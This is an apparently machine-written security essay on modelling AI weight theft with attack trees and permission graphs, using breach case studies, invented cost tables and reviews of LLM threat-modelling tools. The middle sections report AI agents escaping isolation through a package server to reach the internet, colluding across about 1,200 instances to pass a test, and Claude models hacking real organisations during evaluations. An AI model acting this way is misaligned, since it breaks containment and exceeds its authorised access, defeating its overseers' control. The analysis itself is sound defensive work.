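According to *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, people familiar with OpenAI's systems said the repository held code for the company's algorithms but no weights. OpenAI's review found that the researchers read only a limited amount of private data in the repository, and they stopped once they realised how sensitive it was. The intrusion took three people under 72 hours, about the effort of an OC2 operation. Nobody has shown how much further a thief could have gone from the same position.

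An attack tree for weight theft probably would not have included a public help forum, since the forum holds no weights and outsiders run its software. Yet anyone at OpenAI could have found the mistake in the sign-on system by taking a forum token and checking what else it opened. They would have needed hindsight only to know that the forum was worth checking. An identity graph that covered every system accepting staff logins would have contained the link, even if nobody thought the forum was important.

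In early 2023, an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details of AI designs from their conversations. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that the company told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public, partly because the intruder appeared to be an individual with no government ties. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. According to CryptoSlate's summary of the Times' account, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI.

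A weight-theft tree could reasonably leave this forum out, because stealing research know-how needs its own root. The forum could still have helped a later thief work out whom to target. These press accounts don't explain how the intruder got in, so we can't tell whether an analyst could have foreseen the entry point.

### A signing key at Microsoft

The best-documented case for comparison is from outside AI. In 2023, a group that the US government linked to China read the email of more than 500 people, including senior American officials, at 22 organisations. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in 2024.

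The group had obtained a signing key, the secret Microsoft used to confirm that a user had logged in. Anyone who had it could forge a login without knowing the user's password. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired it years earlier. The company had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. A flaw in how Microsoft checked logins let the group use this consumer key to open government mailboxes.

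A tree for "read a government mailbox" would probably have had a leaf for stealing the signing key for business accounts. It would also have needed a leaf for stealing the consumer key, but an analyst who trusted the design documents would have had no reason to add one. As with Hacktron's tokens, a tester could have exposed the link by signing a login with one key and trying it on the other system.

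The State Department noticed the intrusion through an alert it had written itself. The Board could not establish how the group got the key, because Microsoft didn't know. An attack tree based on the official review would therefore lack its first leaf, even though this was one of the most closely studied intrusions of the decade. That is a reason to be cautious about reconstructing less studied ones.

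### Three kinds of miss

The cases contain three different failures, and each damages a tree differently.

An unknown flaw in a known category makes the tree's numbers wrong but leaves its structure intact. The flaws in the package server were of this kind, as was the flaw in the forum's image tool from OpenAI's standpoint. In the running example, a cheap way to run code on a serving machine would lower the cost of the server route. The cut {x, y}, which closes the network exit and keeps storage devices out, would still block that route.

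An unmodelled link between systems is worse, because the tree then omits whole attacks and its cuts may not block every path. Examples include the forum token that gave access to staff accounts, the consumer key that gave access to government mail, and the package server that provided a route to the internet. In each case, the company knew about both systems but missed the link between them.

The third failure is that nobody had listed AI agents acting without authorisation as possible attackers. OpenAI calls the July intrusion the first known attack by a group of such agents. An independent investigation by the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had managed to communicate. RAND's operational capacity classes describe people with budgets, but these agents had no budget and were trying to pass a test, not steal weights. OpenAI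 says that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from this unsolved set.

An analyst is more likely to identify such an attacker by asking what is already running inside the network, and what it could reach if it misbehaved, than by asking who would want the weights. What is running inside the network is worth asking about at other companies too, because The Decoder reports that Anthropic found three Claude models had hacked real organisations during outside evaluations, and that Meta and AISI disclosed related cases.

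A new attacker can get past a cut even when the tree contains every link. Suppose an AI agent in the running example already runs code on a serving machine as part of its job, so it doesn't need b1. Its attack is {b2, x}, which costs $150,000 at the old prices and possibly nothing, since nobody has to pay the agent. The two cuts that rely on b1, {a1, b1, c1} and {a2, b1, c1}, don't stop this attack, but {x, y} and the other three cuts do.

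The July intrusion combined all three failures, which is one reason to be careful with any single explanation of it. The patches to the package server on 5 and 6 July addressed flaws but left the test environment connected to the internet. The agents that had learned to look for that connection also remained, and within days they found another flaw in the same server.

### What one missing branch does

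A forgotten copy of the weights is an especially serious kind of missing link, and OpenAI's clean-up suggests that copies are easy to miss even when a company is searching hard for them. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down and the weights were locked. They then identified one more snapshot, which was getting little use, and shut it down on 29 July.

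Suppose the fictional developer has forgotten a partner company that holds a copy of the weights. A thief can break into the partner and take the copy for $200,000 in total. Call this leaf p. The partner has its own internet connection, so the theft doesn't involve the developer's gateway, and {p} is a minimal attack.

The next table repeats the developer's spending plan and adds the thief's true lowest cost. It also shows the chance that a thief who tries every route succeeds, using the invented assumption that p works 20% of the time, independently of the rest. All money is in thousands of dollars, and each control blocks its leaf completely.

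| Spending | Leaves blocked | Lowest cost in the tree | True lowest cost | Chance of theft in the tree | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100 | 100 | 26% | 41% |
| 80 | a1 | 510 | 200 | 17% | 34% |
| 180 | a1, y | 550 | 200 | 11% | 29% |
| 400 | x, y | No attack | 200 | 0% | 20% |

The developer has spent $400,000 on a "complete" cut, but a thief can still get the weights for $200,000. Spending $80,000 would have raised the thief's lowest cost to the same $200,000, so the other $320,000 added no protection by this measure.

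The general rule is short. Let *K*(*B*) be the lowest cost of a modelled attack after the developer spends *B*, and let *m* be the cost of the cheapest attack that the tree leaves out. If the controls don't affect that attack, the thief's true lowest cost is

min(*K*(*B*), *m*)

Spending on the modelled attacks raises this figure only until *K*(*B*) reaches *m*. If breaking into the partner cost $60,000, the developer's first $80,000 would also be wasted. If it cost $600,000, the first two purchases would be worth as much as calculated from the tree, and the only error would be the claim that the tree is complete.

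### Whether the tree can still rank what it contains

People who use attack trees can reasonably reply that an incomplete ranking is better than none. No tree is complete, they can say, but a developer doesn't need a complete one to see that stolen sessions are an easier route than serving machines and deserve attention first.

The partner example partly supports this. Blocking a1 is the best first purchase with or without the partner in the tree. This is because, under the formula, adding a separate attack can turn a difference between two defences into a tie, as it does for $80,000 and $400,000, but can't put the weaker defence ahead. Adding p also keeps the rows in the same order by chance of theft, though it shrinks every gap between them by a fifth.

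That last measure also restores some of the value of the $400,000, since the true chance of theft falls from 34% to 20% between the second row and the last. The drop applies only to a thief who can afford to try several routes. A thief with $300,000 can afford only the partner route in either row, and succeeds 20% of the time in both. Agents that work through thousands of failed actions may make a thief who tries every route more realistic than before. Fortune quotes Hugging Face as saying that agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster.

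The reply is much weaker as advice on how much to spend and where. Suppose that securing the partner would cost $150,000. The best plan is then to block a1 for $80,000 and p next. Together these cost $230,000 and raise the thief's lowest cost to $510,000. In the original tree, y came second. That was correct among the leaves in the tree, but p, the better second purchase, was missing from it.

The ranking can also go wrong outright if the missing attack shares a step with the known ones. Change the example so that the partner accepts the developer's staff logins. The thief takes over an employee's session (a1, $20,000) and uses it to collect the partner's copy (call this q, $180,000). The total is again $200,000, but the developer's choices now look like this:

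| Spending ($ thousand) | Leaves blocked | True lowest cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100 |
| 80 | a1 | 510 |
| 180 | a1, y | 550 |
| 400 | x, y | 200 |
| 480 | x, y, a1 | No modelled attack |

With the missing link included, the $400,000 defence is worse than the $80,000 one, the opposite of the tree's ranking. The order changed because only the $80,000 defence happens to block a step of the unknown attack. This version of the example is also closer to the real cases, in which Hacktron's researchers and the group that held Microsoft's key both got through because one system accepted logins that belonged to another.

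So the defenders' reply holds if the missing attack has nothing in common with the modelled ones, but can fail if it runs through the same accounts. A developer can find out which of its choices are fragile before an intruder does by adding one invented link at a time between systems in its inventory, recalculating, and noting which defences stop working. In the running example, this check favours adding a1 to the cut, even though it looked redundant in the original tree. For $80,000, a1 protects against every unknown link that starts from a stolen session. Adding a1 doesn't help with the partner that has a separate login, where the developer has to find out that the copy exists.

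## Keeping trees and graphs current as infrastructure changes

A tree can miss a partner's copy of the weights because everyone forgot about it, or because the partner received it after the analysts finished. More careful analysis would have found the forgotten copy, but only regular updates can catch the new one. The parts of a tree or graph also go out of date at very different speeds, so they need separate review schedules. Permissions, for example, need review far more often than the root goal.

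### What changes, and who should track it

The intervals below are rules of thumb, not measurements, and the owners are suggestions.

| What goes out of date | How fast | Update rule | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Hours | Recompute the routes after every change to a role, key policy or trust rule | Identity team |
| Machines, services and connections | Days | Collect the data every night and recompute | Infrastructure team |
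| Where the copies of the weights are | Weeks | Add each copy to the inventory before anyone creates it, and check the inventory monthly | Team that runs the weight store |
| What attackers can do | With each major model release | Re-estimate the leaf values that depend on it, and date them | Red team |
| Root goal and scope | Rarely | Review once a year | Head of security |

Copies of the weights need a named owner most, because a researcher who moves a training snapshot to another cluster may leave no record that the graph software collects.

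Some events should force a review whatever the date. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants couldn't agree how often to update models of AI risk. They did generally agree that changes in the evidence should trigger updates, rather than fixed schedules alone. Their examples include a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack campaign and the failure of a core assumption. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) adds planned changes to the system and prominent attacks on other companies' products. For weights, the main events are these:

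| Event | What to review |
|---|---|
| A new cluster | Its copies, job scheduler, storage and outside connections, before anyone loads weights onto it |
| A new partner | Whether it will hold a copy, who there can reach it, and whether it accepts the developer's logins |
| An incident, at the developer or elsewhere | Whether the tree contains the link that the intruder used |
| A new type of escalation path | Every permission in the graph, including the old ones |
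| A much more capable AI model | Cost, skill and success on the leaves that it could help with |

A newly discovered type of escalation path is easy to mishandle because nothing in the developer's own systems has changed. If the software recomputes the graph only after an infrastructure change, it won't apply the rule for the new path to years-old permissions.

### Refreshing a graph

Suppose the fictional developer collects its permissions once a day, and an administrator gives a role access to the weight store for two hours. If the grant could come at any time of day, the collection has a 2/24 (about 8%) chance of catching it. If the same thing happens every week at random times, the chance of catching at least one grant in a year is about 99%. But maintenance jobs tend to run at a fixed hour, and a collection that runs at a fixed hour outside that window will always miss the grant. Reading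 the cloud platform's log of permission changes as well is safer, because the log records even brief grants.

Tools that generate attack trees don't have to recompute everything after every change. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a set of such tools for robots, which treats three kinds of change differently. A reconfiguration requires a complete rerun, because data may now flow differently. After a system update, the tools can just refresh the list of software that each component depends on. When the public database of vulnerabilities changes, perhaps daily, they can generate a new tree.

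In a graph that assumes attackers never lose privileges, adding a fact can only add conclusions, so the software can continue its forward search from the new fact. Removing a fact is harder because conclusions can depend on each other. Suppose that in the invented cluster, the serving machine can also change files on the storage server. The developer patches the serving program and stops the front end from writing to the storage server, which closes both routes. A careless update might still keep the conclusions that the attacker controls the serving machine and can change its programs, because each follows from the other. The software has to delete every conclusion that depended on the removed facts, then restore only those that still follow from the remaining facts. A full nightly rerun is a useful check on these updates, and the run times reported for MulVAL and AWSHound suggest that most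 developers could run one every night.

Next, the software compares today's routes with yesterday's. Comparing only the number of routes is a poor way to do this. If 25 new employees gain access to the code repository in the 430-route example, the count rises to 455, but every new route still passes through training role T. A new link from a monitoring account straight to the decryption key adds only one route but may matter far more. The software should send an alert when a new route to the weights avoids every control in the cut the developer has chosen. It can list other new routes in a daily report. A sudden fall in the number of routes also needs checking, because the collector may have lost access to part of the network.

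It is hard to tell how many companies work like this. In SpecterOps' *Trends in Identity Attack Path Management 2026* (2026), 35% of respondents said they had fully implemented a tool for managing identity attack paths, up from 21% in 2025. SpecterOps sells such a tool and commissioned the survey. The research firm Omdia questioned 541 decision-makers at organisations with at least 10,000 employees, which leaves out smaller AI developers. Some 39% also reported that they now evaluate attack paths continuously, up from 16%. It is unclear which group this figure covers, because the text gives it as a share of organisations that have a tool, while a chart gives 40% for all respondents. Among those with a tool, 45% named real-time detection of attack paths as a gap.

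### A year of permission changes in one company's cloud

*Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) provides rare data on how permissions drift. It covers the non-human identities (accounts that programs use) of one large customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, in about 100 snapshots over about a year.

About 11,000 of these identities held at least one permission at the first snapshot, and roughly 20,000 more appeared or came back into use later. A graph built on the first day and never refreshed would have missed almost two-thirds of the identities seen during the year. However, of the roughly 12,000 later identities with a long enough history to judge, 99.2% came to share a set of permissions with one of the original identities, nearly always from the first snapshot in which they appeared.

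Parisel then looked for identities whose permissions cycled. In the paper's example, an account goes directly from Reader, which can only view resources, to Owner, which has full control, but returns to Reader through Contributor. An assessment based on a snapshot from the Reader phase would give the account a low risk rating. Parisel argues that the rating should reflect the most powerful permissions anywhere in the cycle.

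In the largest group examined, 132 of about 1,200 identities went through a cycle with at least one such one-way step. In a second group of about 20, six identities changed permissions, and five followed the same pattern, which suggests a shared automated process. A third group of about 20 had no cycles.

A single snapshot misses these cycles, but the study's findings are less alarming than its phrase "irreversible escalation" suggests. Parisel encodes each cycle as a number that records whether each step raised, lowered or kept the level of privilege. The number for the five matching identities is 1/30, which under the paper's rules means that they swapped permissions but no step made them more powerful by this measure.

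The evidence that the cycles persist is also weaker than it looks. The strongest patterns appeared in 18 of 21 observation windows. The paper calls these windows independent but defines them all as ending at the same snapshot, so each longer window contains the shorter ones, and one cycle near the end can appear in many of them. This overlap also makes it easier to predict lasting patterns from a short window. Predictions from 18 or 21 snapshots produced no false alarms, but Parisel acknowledges that they were made and checked on data from the same period. The study doesn't connect any cycle to a real security incident.

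The level of privilege is the wrong thing to track for weight theft, because two roles can have the same score when only one can read the weight store. Parisel's data record how broadly a role applies, for example to a whole subscription (a section of a customer's cloud), but not which subscription it applies to. A developer copying the method should record, for each identity, whether any set of permissions it held in the past year allowed it to read the weights or use their key. If so, the graph should keep that link, marked as intermittent, until someone removes the process that creates it.

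### What upkeep costs

Little has been published on how long it takes to maintain an attack tree, so the following budget is invented. The fictional developer has a full-size tree with 120 leaves, and checking one leaf takes 15 minutes. Four complete reviews a year take 120 hours.

Alternatively, the developer could review a leaf only when a change affects it. Suppose there are 150 relevant changes a year, each of which affects one leaf and takes five minutes to match to the tree. Matching the changes and reviewing the affected leaves would take 50 hours. One complete review a year, to catch changes that nobody reported, would bring the total to 80 hours. At 270 changes a year, the two methods would take the same time.

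Speed is a better reason than cost to review changes as they happen. With quarterly reviews, a change waits about six weeks on average before anyone reviews it, which is long enough for a thief to use a new route. The difference of 40 hours is one working week, which costs little compared with the $400,000 that the developer might spend on controls.

Model releases can push the work over this budget. If a new AI model affects 40 leaves, re-estimating them takes 10 hours, so six such releases a year add 60 hours and bring the total to 140. To reduce this work, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends recording the assumptions behind each value, the evidence for them, and how confident the analysts are. If 40 leaves rely on the assumption "an attacker can't get a capable model without safeguards", the analysts can look up those leaves when it fails and reconsider the evidence once instead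 of 40 times.

The nearest published figures are for creating a threat model rather than keeping it current. Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026), in *ThreatForest*, cite guidance that a manual threat-modelling session usually takes 90 to 120 minutes, involves several teams, and often needs repeating. Their software, which uses a language model to draw attack trees from a program's code, took 9.2 minutes and cost $7.78 per application. That time excludes the expert review they say the trees need before anyone relies on them.

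### How well language models draw trees and graphs

Language models are good at listing weaknesses in a described system. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested their own GPT-5-based tool on two applications that contain deliberate flaws. The tool worked from diagrams and descriptions, and at its best settings it covered 65 of the 70 known flaws, compared with 39 for Microsoft's rule-based tool. The researchers did not count false threats, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would also have scored well.

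Their figures also allow a check on the overlap method for estimating how many attacks two groups of analysts have missed. The larger application had 63 flaws. One setting found 54 and another found 52, with 48 in common and 58 found in total. The method therefore estimates that there were 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5 flaws, which suggests that almost none were missed, but five were. Two runs of the same model are likely to miss the same flaws, so a developer shouldn't use them as its two independent groups.

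Joining the weaknesses into a working attack is harder. In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to reconstruct four published car hacks, after removing the reports of each hack from the reference material. Over 320 runs, the models at least partly covered the initial entry in 95% of them, but the step of running malicious code on the target in only 15%. That step often depended on details such as one manufacturer's Bluetooth software. The best model averaged 64.8 out of 100, but it also did the scoring. The study tested attacks on cars rather than computing clusters, but a model without information about the developer's job scheduler would probably have similar trouble with the middle of a route, so the missing details have to come from infrastructure data.

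A model can also produce a plausible attack graph that doesn't match the real system. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) had four models reconstruct seven attack graphs and then score the results out of 10. When the models were given only the names of the security controls instead of a full description of the scenario, average faithfulness to the original graphs fell from 7.6 to 6.0, but the score for realistic, coherent attack paths fell only from 9.1 to 8.5. Even these scores overstate the models' ability, because the models were given the exact number of nodes and links to draw. Reviewers therefore need to check a generated graph against the real system.

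Other studies describe the errors in more detail:

- Leo and colleagues' trees scored 0.64 out of 1 from a panel of language models. The most common defects in the threats behind them were exaggerated claims and components that the application didn't have. Only 29% of the labels linking steps to known attack techniques were defensible. A single request to the same model raised this to 63%, but produced 87 attack steps per application instead of 240.
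- *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gave models the full text of published papers and asked them to draw the attacks. Between 65% and 70% of the graphs had no errors, and at most 5% had several. The errors included invented nodes and unsupported links.
- In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), models often missed threats that follow from an earlier one. They recognised that eavesdropping on a mobile network exposes data, for example, but not that it could lead to tampering.
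- *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) found answers with invented categories and explanations that contradicted their own conclusions. It advises against letting the models it tested work autonomously.

Another weakness of Leo and colleagues' software is that it draws a separate tree for each threat, so a compromised role that enables two threats appears twice. An analyst who joins these trees has to merge the duplicate leaves before calculating anything.

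The studies by Adamov, Leo, Pi and their colleagues all used models released in 2025, and newer ones probably do better. The models that broke into AISI's test network in December 2026 found the middle of their routes by experimenting on the network itself. But the studies tested drawing from scratch or classifying threats, not updating, which requires a model to change the right leaves of a tree and leave the other hundred or so alone.

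A developer can limit the damage from the model's mistakes by having it propose individual edits instead of a new tree. Ordinary software then calculates the minimal attacks with and without each edit. If an attack disappears, a person needs to check the reason, such as a closed connection. Before relying on the model, the developer can test it by giving it last year's tree and change log and comparing its edits with the ones analysts made, counting the changes it missed and the ones it invented.

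The model shouldn't approve its own work. Malacaria and Zhang found that models gave a poor defence plan an average score of 1.76 without a label and 3.44 when it was labelled "optimal". The best plan scored 4.82 without a label. A model reviewing an edit should therefore not see who proposed it or whether anyone has called it correct. If the attackers in scope include AI agents, a person also has to approve any edit that removes a leaf about them.

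### Signs of a stale model

Anyone who receives a tree or graph can check whether it is current without redoing the analysis. One check is to pick ten machines or accounts from it at random and see whether they still exist. If several don't, the data is old. Another is to look in the graph for the ten newest machines in the company's inventory. If any are missing, that is a more serious finding than outdated entries.

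The edit history can also show whether analysts are maintaining the tree. If the company has opened a cluster and signed a partner in the past six months but no leaf has changed, the analysts have probably stopped updating the tree. New dates on every leaf but no changed values suggest that someone approved the tree without reading it. It may be correct to leave some values unchanged, but in December 2026 the estimates for a2 and b1 should at least carry a note about the AISI test.

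The tree should also reflect recent incidents. After OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal package server in July 2026, any developer with a similar server had reason to add that link or record why it didn't apply. If the tree contains neither, its owner may not have reviewed it since the incident.
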